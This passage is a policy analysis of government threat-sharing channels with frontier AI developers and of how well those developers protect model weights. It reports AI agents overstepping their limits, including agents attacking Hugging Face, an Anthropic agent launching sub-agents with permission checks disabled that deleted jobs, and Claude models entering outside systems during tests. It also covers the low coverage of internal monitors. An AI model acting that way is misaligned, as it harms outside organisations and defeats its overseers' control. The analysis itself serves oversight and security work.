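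In February 2026 Nick Andersen, now CISA's acting director, said that a draft memo about the AI-ISAC was still circulating and that he knew of no timeline. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. His concern is reasonable because the Frontier Model Forum already does some of this work, but companies outside the Forum are still waiting for the centre, which the government doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

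CISA has made more progress with ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils in which infrastructure companies and officials discuss threats. It succeeds an advisory council from 2006 that, according to Andersen, had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, including one for industries that don't fit the traditional infrastructure sectors. That type could suit AI developers, because the government doesn't treat AI as a separate sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that proposes making AI a sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would open a range of federal services to AI companies.

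ANCHOR-CI doesn't appear to protect companies from lawsuits over what they share. Section 871 lets the homeland security secretary exempt an advisory committee from the law that normally opens its meetings to the public. This helps companies speak frankly, but customers could still sue a company for passing on their data. Companies that want protection from such lawsuits have to rely on the 2015 law.

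### A sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency with the same initials, protects companies from liability when they share cyber-threat data, monitor their networks or take defensive measures. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it also protects them from antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that without the act, some defensive monitoring might break wiretapping rules.

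Suppose a developer finds an intruder and wants to send its own logs to the government and two competitors. The logs contain customers' addresses as well as the intruder's. While the law is in force, the developer's lawyers can check the transfer against a known set of conditions. If the law has lapsed, they have to consider privacy, wiretapping and competition rules separately. That could take days, and by then the data may be nearly useless.

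Congress wrote the law to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. It has since extended the law only for short periods, and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 2026).

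Most of the affected industries want a long renewal. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a provision in the House's defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. The provision would also define AI in the law and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat data in real time (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Supporters include banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

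The obstacles to renewing the cyber information-sharing law have little to do with threat intelligence. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The defence bill stalled in the Senate in July, and the Democratic leader there cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall funding as reasons.

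Even a permanent law might not cover everything AI developers want to share, such as data on distillation. Mondaq advises companies that are unsure whether their sharing qualifies to ask a lawyer about other protection, such as a contract with the government. A large developer can easily afford this, but a start-up may decide it is simpler to share nothing.

### Software flaws and early access to models

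President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, mainly in response to AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for such flaws within 30 days, with help from the NSA and CISA and voluntary participation by companies. In mid-July, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the government was bringing together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse is now called Gold Eagle.

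If a developer's model discovers a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, the developer can report it to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and merges duplicate reports, since several models may find the same flaw in the same week. It then informs the software's maker through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University and helps decide which repairs are most urgent. Andersen told a conference in August that defenders would need "ruthless prioritization" because AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

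Gold Eagle handles only flaws, so companies still have to report active attacks through the older channels. Gold Eagle's funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The Research Service also warns that attackers may target federal systems that store sensitive details of models and threats. An intruder who copied the clearinghouse's list of unrepaired flaws could use them in further attacks.

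The order's other main measure is a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The NSA's director uses a classified testing process to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The government and the developer can also choose those partners together. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

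Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public test could show attackers what the government can and can't detect. But outsiders then can't judge how well the government protects the unreleased models it receives, although the order calls for protection against hackers and insiders.

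Neither measure is designed to warn a developer about an attack on itself. Under the early-access framework, companies give the government information about models. Under Gold Eagle, information passes in both directions, but it concerns software flaws. A developer benefits, like any other user, when a program it uses is fixed. If an agency learned that a foreign service had bribed a technician at a developer's data centre, neither measure would cover the warning, because it would not concern a software flaw or a new model.

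### The partnerships promised in NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that deals directly with protecting developers. Section 4(c) of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the NSA's AI Security Center.

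The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which security teams attack AI systems, help with vetting staff, and better protection of data centres. They may also include research that companies can't do alone, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum mentions distillation, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) links this to the White House's accusation against China in April.

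This list covers much of what a developer would need from the state to resist foreign intelligence services. But the word "may" leaves the agencies free to offer only part of it. The memorandum also depends on available funding and creates no enforceable right, so a developer couldn't sue under it if the NSA knew of a planned theft and chose not to warn them.

The memorandum also calls for the intelligence agencies to collect more information about foreign AI technologies that threaten US security. It directs the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies and partners, but that passage doesn't mention developers. Officials could still pass relevant findings to companies under section 4(c).

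A developer's access to intelligence could also depend on its relations with the administration. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat-intelligence sharing. The White House evidently saw that a contract dispute could end useful intelligence sharing, but an exception limited to a year is a weak basis for long-term cooperation.

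It is unclear what the agencies had set up by 3 October. The memorandum doesn't require them to name their partners or publish the terms, so there may be arrangements the public can't see. The agencies' September advisory on distillation addressed one of the problems named in section 4(c), but it was public, so it couldn't contain much secret intelligence.

On 4 October, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) still thought CISA's apparent absence could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators. A developer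 that receives a suspicious message on a Saturday night now has several federal bodies it might call, and may not know which one has an analyst on duty.

### Why secret warnings are hard to use

Intelligence agencies often find it hardest to share the warnings that developers would value most. Suppose the NSA reads a foreign service's messages and learns that the service has recruited a technician at a leased data hall. If the NSA names the technician and the developer dismisses him, the foreign service may guess that somebody is reading its messages. The NSA could then lose access to messages that would have revealed many later attacks.

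The NSA could instead advise the developer to review access to its leased halls. That would protect the source, but the developer has probably heard similar advice many times and might do nothing. Agencies often seek a compromise, such as telling a company what to look for without explaining how they learned of the threat.

Sharing intelligence without explanation works well for technical traces, because a developer can search its logs for an address in a few minutes without knowing the reason. It works less well when the advice is expensive to follow. A company is unlikely to halt a large training run or replace thousands of components if the official asking can't say why.

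Giving company staff security clearances solves part of the problem. A cleared security chief could read the full report in a secure room and judge how seriously to take it. But she couldn't tell her uncleared engineers why they had to stop their other work and rebuild a system. Many of the people who understand a developer's systems best may also be ineligible for a clearance, for instance because they aren't US citizens.

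Companies also need suitable rooms and computers to handle classified information. If the nearest approved terminal is across town, an urgent warning may reach the right person hours late. A company might also be unable to load the traces into its own detection software, because software holding classified data must run on approved machines.

Companies face a similar difficulty when they report to the government. A developer that sees a suspicious group asking about pathogens can't judge whether the group is dangerous without knowing what the intelligence agencies know. Reporting every such question exposes many innocent researchers, but if the developer reports only what alarms its own staff, it may leave out the detail an analyst would have found most useful.

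### A proposed fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent "AI Threat Fusion Center" where security-cleared staff from the government and frontier developers would analyse threats together. It would have its own classified communications and computers. Government analysts could explain what hostile groups are trying to do, and developers could show how such attempts appear in their models' records. The companies would use the results to set safeguards and test their models against realistic threats.

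Hersman argues that no such two-way classified channel exists, and that existing bodies lack the legal powers, equipment and security-cleared staff to provide one. She suggests including the centre in the work that section 4(c) requires. Similarly, IAPS has proposed a single federal point for information on AI risk, and CSET has argued for sharing intelligence with frontier developers.

Hersman is mainly concerned that states or terrorists could use AI models to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service is a different problem, although the same security-cleared staff and secure rooms could help with both. A centre built to her priorities would probably employ more biologists than specialists in hacking or espionage, so its mandate would have to explicitly include protecting developers.

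The proposal would also add another body to the many already working in this area. Hersman wants the centre to complement the Forum and the ISACs, but the government has been unable to launch even the AI-ISAC, which needs fewer clearances and less secure equipment. The centre could start with two or three developers and a few analysts in an existing government building. This would avoid a long dispute over mandates, but smaller developers would have to wait to join.

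A joint centre could also give intelligence agencies more access to the conversations that millions of people have with AI models. Hersman calls for strong protection of civil liberties, but that protection would depend on rules the public might never see. A reasonable limit would be for developers to search their own records and pass on only what matches a specific threat. Agencies might object that they can't describe the threat precisely enough without revealing secrets.

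Developers with cleared staff in the centre could also gain an unfair advantage over competitors, since they would hear about threats first and might learn something about the government's plans as a customer. The centre could reduce this advantage by sending unclassified versions of threat reports to every developer at the same time.

The main benefit of a fusion centre would be that someone who knows the developer's systems could help decide what to pass on. An intelligence analyst may not realise that a software version number alone would be enough for an engineer to find the problem. The basic difficulty with secret warnings would remain, because most of the engineers who act on them would still be outside the centre.

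### When Anthropic had to withdraw its models

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for eighteen days in June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the cause was a narrow jailbreak that didn't work universally.

Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along and had no shared facts. The new channels did not help because they barely existed. The early-access framework was not due until August and the NSA partnerships not until October.

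With a working channel, government and company testers could have run the jailbreak together and recorded how often it worked and what it let an attacker do. Sharing the same results could have settled some of the dispute. The two sides might still have disagreed about how much risk the country should accept and who should decide, because tests can't answer those questions.

The withdrawal may also discourage companies from volunteering information. If a developer tells the government about a weakness and then has to take its product off the market for eighteen days, its competitors may decide not to report their own weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. The government could reassure companies by separating the people who receive warnings from those who issue orders, but it can't promise to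 ignore a serious danger.

### Incidents that governments learn about late

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further cases of AI agents breaking out of their intended limits. CNA reports that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered it. Voluntary sharing is weakest in such cases, because disclosure most damages the reputation of the company that knows most about the incident.

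Delay harms other developers too. An early warning from one company could have led others to check whether their own test environments had a route to the internet. The organisations whose systems the agents entered also need to know quickly, since they may have to replace passwords and look for anything the agents left behind.

A developer has some legitimate reasons to delay reporting an incident. It may need days to find out whether its own agent was responsible, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, and an early report could contain mistakes. But it can send the victim and CISA a short provisional warning of the intrusion on the first day, before it understands the whole incident, and correct it later.

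On 12 November the president's task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on them. The group also considered how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Developers could be given similar protection, such as limits on penalties if they report promptly and honestly. But if the limits were too generous, a careless company could avoid responsibility just by filing a report.

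### The encryption discoveries

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption methods in current use. It told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither the agencies nor the companies said which methods were affected.

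Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, mathematical structures used in post-quantum cryptography. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic first gave the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, and said they had no practical consequences for current systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told the Wall Street Journal the warning concerned a different discovery. The close timing made the warning harder to interpret.

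The official messages also seemed to conflict. The NSA called the threat "significant", but a joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters was unable to reconcile the two statements (*US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption*, The National, 2026). They are compatible if the main danger lies in the future. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so encryption that will fail in five years is already a serious problem for anyone whose data must stay secret for twenty.

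PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported the next day that the companies supported the government's advice. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) lists the eight that signed a joint statement, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details. Cloudflare also moved its deadline for the encryption upgrade from 2029 to 2027.

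The exchange worked well in some respects. The companies told the government before the public, and the published advice gave attackers no obvious clue about where to look. The NSA listed encryption methods to remove without stating that anyone had broken them, and suggested larger versions of older methods as a temporary measure.

It was less helpful to organisations that had received no briefing. Prince reportedly advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used families of methods, could be vulnerable. According to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), two sources told the Financial Times that a common form of RSA remained unbroken. An engineer couldn't tell from these statements which systems to repair first.

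The discoveries also affect the protection of model weights, since a foreign intelligence service could record encrypted transfers between sites and read them later. The NSA warned that firmware signatures and hardware security features may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Attestation, which lets a developer verify a chip before sending it any weights, relies on such features. A developer buying chips in 2027 therefore has good reason to ask which signature method the chips use.

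Cornelißen also relays reports by the New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before the public warning, and that any further work would be done by a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. If the reports are accurate, the agency was influencing what the companies studied as well as sharing information with them.

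One argument for such a request is that many governments would steal a way to break common encryption, and a smaller team is easier to protect. But a pause by two American companies doesn't stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weakness. The NSA also collects foreign communications, so it benefits if some encryption stays breakable, and the public has to trust it to put repairing everyone's systems first.

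### Britain and the EU

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the American encryption warning the same day. Its head, Richard Horne, advised organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their most urgent changes by 1 January 2031, more than three years after Cloudflare's new deadline. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, later told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and sound but posed no immediate danger. The NCSC had evidently seen details that the public had not, but it is unclear whether they came from the American agencies or from the companies.

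The EU's main channel is the incident reports that signatories of the Code of Practice send to the AI Office. If the AI Office learned from a report how thieves had entered one developer's network, it could warn the others, but it would have to leave out anything that identified the victim. There are so few frontier developers that competitors might work out whose weights had been stolen even from a carefully worded warning.

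## What have the developers adopted, and how do we know?

Most public information about developers' security comes from the developers themselves. The EU's AI Office receives fuller accounts in confidence, and intelligence agencies may know even more. Customers, investors and researchers have to rely on company policies and reports, press leaks, a few outside checks and the security failures that become public.

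### What each kind of evidence can prove

Public promises are the weakest evidence of adoption, because they show what a company is willing to commit to but not whether it has bought the equipment or trained the staff. California's SB 53 makes these promises stronger evidence by requiring large developers to follow the plans they publish.

A company's account of what it already does is more useful than its plans, because a false claim could bring a penalty under SB 53 and many employees could notice it. But the company chooses what to list, and a control can exist without working well. For example, a company can truthfully report that two people approve every request for access even if the second person never reads the requests. Admissions of weakness are more believable than claims of strength, because a company gains little by inventing a weakness.

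Leaks can reveal what a company would prefer to hide, but readers seldom learn how much an anonymous source saw, or whether they want a bigger security budget, a tougher law or revenge on a former employer. Without documents, an anonymous leak is probably no better evidence than a company's own report, though the company is likely to overstate its security and the source to understate it.

An outside audit is the best evidence that defences work if the auditor had real access, imitated a particular class of attacker and published the results. Such an audit is much stronger evidence than a review of paperwork.

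Observed failures are the hardest evidence to dispute, but each proves only that one weakness existed at one time. They also make candid companies look worse than secretive ones. Anthropic has a long public record of mistakes, probably in part because it publishes so much about itself.

### Seven developers compared

Most developers' safety policies now cover the protection of model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found the topic in 11 of the policies it compared. Nine policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company plans to add safeguards. The nine include the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

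The policies differ in form, so the EU's Code of Practice is the easiest basis for comparison. Signatories have to aim for at least roughly SL3 and adopt the Code's listed measures or equivalents.

| Developer | Attackers it says it defends against | Controls it has named | Date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies; its own standard excludes sophisticated insiders and advanced state attacks | Ten, including egress limits, two-person approval and hardware keys | August 2026 | A METR employee tested its monitoring of AI agents |
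| OpenAI | The Code's minimum | Time-limited access, approval by several people, restricted outgoing traffic, stronger isolation of untrusted code | 2024 and August 2026 | METR investigated the agents' behaviour in the July attack |
| Google DeepMind | The Code's minimum; its own framework recommends levels starting at about SL2 | Layered entry, locked racks, encrypted drives and security chips in Google's data centres | 2020 to 2025 | Evidence at the Ding trial |
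| Microsoft | The Code's minimum | The Code's measures or equivalents | 2025 | US government review of the 2023 email intrusion |
| Amazon | The Code's minimum | The Code's measures or equivalents | 2025 | None known |
| xAI | The Code's minimum | The Code's measures or equivalents | 2025 | None known |
| Meta | Has not accepted the Code's minimum | None under the Code | 2025 | None known |

None of these outside checks tested whether a thief could copy model weights. The review of Microsoft dealt with email accounts, and METR studied what AI agents did. At the Ding trial, prosecutors only listed Google's protections. No developer on the list appears to have published a test of its defences against a particular class of attacker.

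Outsiders have also graded the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks, among other things, whether a provider has set a measurable security target for each level of danger. One provider scored 0 percent on this point because its targets contained no numbers. It promised measures based on RAND's study only "if and when" it found evidence that its models were proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors", but the provider gave no date for extending this protection to state-level actors.

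Such a score measures a company's written policy, so a well-guarded company with a vague policy would score badly. But the conditional promise also has a practical problem, because some of the stronger protections take years to build. A company that waits for a test result before starting may have to keep a dangerous model behind its old defences while it builds new ones.

The public record is thinner for developers elsewhere. None of the nine companies with capability thresholds is Chinese or has its headquarters in the EU, though one, G42, is from the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission lists the French developer Mistral among the Code's signatories, which is evidence of a commitment but not of which security measures Mistral has installed.

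Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of many of their models, so those weights don't need protection from theft. The companies still have unreleased models and know-how to protect. The clearest public sign of protection in China is that the government restricts travel by AI staff, but these restrictions don't show how the companies secure their networks or buildings.

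### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards cover both misuse by customers and theft of model weights. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed the security measures it planned. The list, which is on the company's page of policy updates, has 17 entries and was explicitly non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). Some entries went beyond ordinary practice. Anthropic planned to divide knowledge of its training techniques into compartments, and to plant decoys, including fake model weights, that would raise an alarm when an intruder accessed them. It also planned to sweep its premises for intruders and surveillance devices.

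On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, whether or not a state had recruited them. Previously it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, which is hard to accept because these insiders have the easiest route to the weights.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. The controls it named were egress limits, controls on changes to its systems, restrictions on the software that staff computers can run, and two-person authorisation. It conceded that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". By the following February, it considered the standard to have proved feasible. This shows that a company can operate under such controls, but not that they would prevent theft.

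Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from its standard also appears to conflict with the EU's Code, which it has signed and which requires a Security Goal that includes insiders. The two may be compatible, since Anthropic could have reported a stricter goal to the AI Office than its own standard sets, or the Code may allow a narrow reading of "insiders". The AI Office can check this in the report it receives, but the public can't.

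### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to safeguards that would reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to do itself is widest for security. It recommends protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and about the same for models that could automate the work of large research teams. For the first kind of model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. For the second, it promises exploratory security projects and much closer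 monitoring of its own AI development. So Anthropic thinks such models probably need SL4, but it has not committed to reaching SL4 on its own.

Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. This argument has some force when applied to theft, because if three developers have equally capable models and only one reaches SL4, a foreign intelligence service can steal from one of the other two. It is weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, because a thief who can't breach that developer can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic has also said it will follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

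The recommendations are unusually explicit about the risk from executives. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic calls for controls that would restrict even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers.

Anthropic sets out its plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public targets that it may revise. The main security goal is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which would be before that deadline.

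Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full text with all its full-time employees. This provides a modest internal check, because many people could recognise a false claim, but it also spreads information that Anthropic thinks could help attackers more widely within the company.

### What Anthropic conceded in August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report in mid-August 2026, covering events up to mid-July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic's protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against such attackers.

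Anthropic's statement about itself is strong evidence, since the company is admitting a weakness and knows its own defences best. Its statement about everyone else is weaker evidence because it has no obvious way to inspect Google's or OpenAI's defences, and a company that admits a weakness has a motive to believe that its competitors share it.

The company listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether, for example, the egress limit covers every exit from the network. The redactions are defensible for the same reason as those in the roadmap, but they make the list nearly impossible for outsiders to evaluate.

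Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It thinks attackers are improving faster than defences, and that demand for stolen weights may rise as other ways of copying a model are blocked. If customer checks and measures against distillation make it more expensive to copy a model through its answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. This economic reasoning seems right, although a company that can afford thousands of fraudulent accounts may not be able to carry out a break-in.

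As far as is known, no outsider reviewed the report before publication. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for an external review. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust had not asked for one and recommends that it do so next time. Under its policy, Anthropic expects to have at least one independent reviewer once its models reach the threshold for automated research.

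### Failures that tested Anthropic's controls

In April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software query a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which remained accessible for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Anthropic then contained the access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data.

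*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay apparently from spring 2026, describes an unauthorised group using a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. This may be the same incident. The essay also says that in March Anthropic exposed information about the model through a misconfigured website system and accidentally published the source code of Claude Code.

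A second incident happened inside the company. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it kept no monitoring record. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

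In the third failure, Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the first intrusion, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

All three cases came to light through a tip, a visible loss of data or a competitor's announcement, rather than through Anthropic's routine monitoring. Low coverage partly explains this. Anthropic's monitor examined only 0.2 percent of one large category of internal traffic, in which models use software tools. If it picked requests independently at that rate, an agent would have to make about 350 requests to have an even chance of at least one being examined. Coverage of common coding agents was much higher. An employee of METR who spent three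 weeks attacking the monitoring system found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

An egress limit only gives people more time to notice a theft of weights, and these cases are a reason to doubt that anyone at Anthropic would notice quickly. They don't prove that Anthropic would miss a theft, though. The monitor covers what AI models do, while separate systems log human access and outgoing data, and those may work better. Incidents that monitoring catches early are also less likely to become serious enough to publish.

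Another mistake shows how a company's own report can be wrong without dishonesty. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its data-labelling vendors' traffic without the filters that block help with biological weapons. During that time, roughly 50,000 people vetted only by the vendors had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

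The gap began in the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, whose safeguards against misuse rely on such filters. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, the company rated the relevant weapons risk as very low. It had to correct that rating in August. An outside auditor who tested the vendors' accounts might have found the gap within a day.

### OpenAI's conditions for Astra

OpenAI has published less detail about how it guards its weights, but one of its rules applies earlier. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into High and Critical. A model that has reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, needs extra security "during development", whether or not the company plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this an exception among such policies. The rule covers the months before a launch, and lawyers dispute whether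 the EU's AI Act applies during that period.

OpenAI soon applied the rule. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the still-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause accompanied the tighter isolation and training delays that followed the Hugging Face attack.

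Stopping work is better evidence than a promise, because the company loses time by doing it. The stoppage suggests that OpenAI's leaders took the conditions seriously, at least that month. Outsiders still rely on OpenAI to tell them what the conditions were and when each project met them. The conditions also can't be matched to a RAND level, because OpenAI's rule requires extra security based on what a model can do, without specifying which attackers that security should stop.

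The purpose of the measures also limits what we can learn from them about protection against theft. Isolation that keeps an agent from reaching the internet makes it harder for a hacker to get in by the same route, but it does much less to stop an engineer with legitimate access or a technician in a rented data hall. Preventing theft is still closely connected to the measures' purpose, because someone who stole a model with Critical hacking skills could use it to attack others without any of OpenAI's safeguards.

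*Closing the AI Security Gap* identifies two ways in which the rule could fail to cover a dangerous model. A company may never test a version built only for internal research, such as one without safeguards, or a model may be more dangerous than anything on sale and still fall short of Critical. As a remedy, the essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of all internal models and automatically run a first check on each one. It also recommends protecting riskier internal models against at least OC4 attackers, a class that includes ordinary operations by leading states.

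OpenAI's framework also calls for public summaries of findings from internal and independent security audits. A summary that named the auditor and described the attackers the auditor simulated would be more useful than another list of controls.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' summary in Daily Sabah. The Financial Times also cited security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

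It is unclear who carried out those assessments, when, and with what access. Findings from a team that spent weeks trying to break in would deserve far more confidence than those from a consultant who compared questionnaire answers with RAND's list.

One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. She is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, and she told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, she considers this well below what they would need against a state such as China. Being named makes Rosen more accountable than an anonymous source, but she does not appear to have published the study behind her assessment, so readers can't check her evidence or method.

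Her conclusion about Anthropic is plausible even without the study. RAND's SL3 requires a system that can probably stop insiders, and Anthropic excludes the insiders with the best access. OpenAI has made no comparable admission. The alleged bugging by Abdulrahman Alfozan and staff complaints about security suggest weaknesses, but neither is a test against SL3. Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments.

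Two earlier estimates appear similar. In the talk *Security* on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, placed most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures and that some companies were much further behind. She presented this as her own estimate, since no company publishes its level. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark forbids from SL2 upwards. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 but gave no basis for the figure.

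| Date | Who judged | Companies | Judgement | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most frontier developers | Finishing SL2, moving into SL3 | Personal estimate |
| Spring 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Frontier companies in general | Broadly SL3 | None |
| December 2026 | Two unnamed people | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below SL3 | Security assessments, unpublished |
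| December 2026 | Rosen | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not fully SL3 | Her own study, apparently unpublished |

The four judgements come from different people, cover different groups of companies, and rest on different and mostly unknown information. They therefore can't show that developers moved from SL2 to nearly SL3 in eighteen months and then stalled. Thiergart's "moving into SL3" and the Financial Times' "just below SL3" could describe the same defences.

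The same rating may also require stronger defences now, because criminals get better tools over time. A developer could therefore have worked hard on security since 2025 and still have the same rating.

A single security rating also hides how much a company's protections vary. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on staff computers, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* classes as an SL4 measure. But it limits outbound data at the network level, whereas SL4 calls for hardware limits, and its protections against insiders fall short of SL3. An attacker would look for the weakest protection, so the lowest rating matters more than the average.

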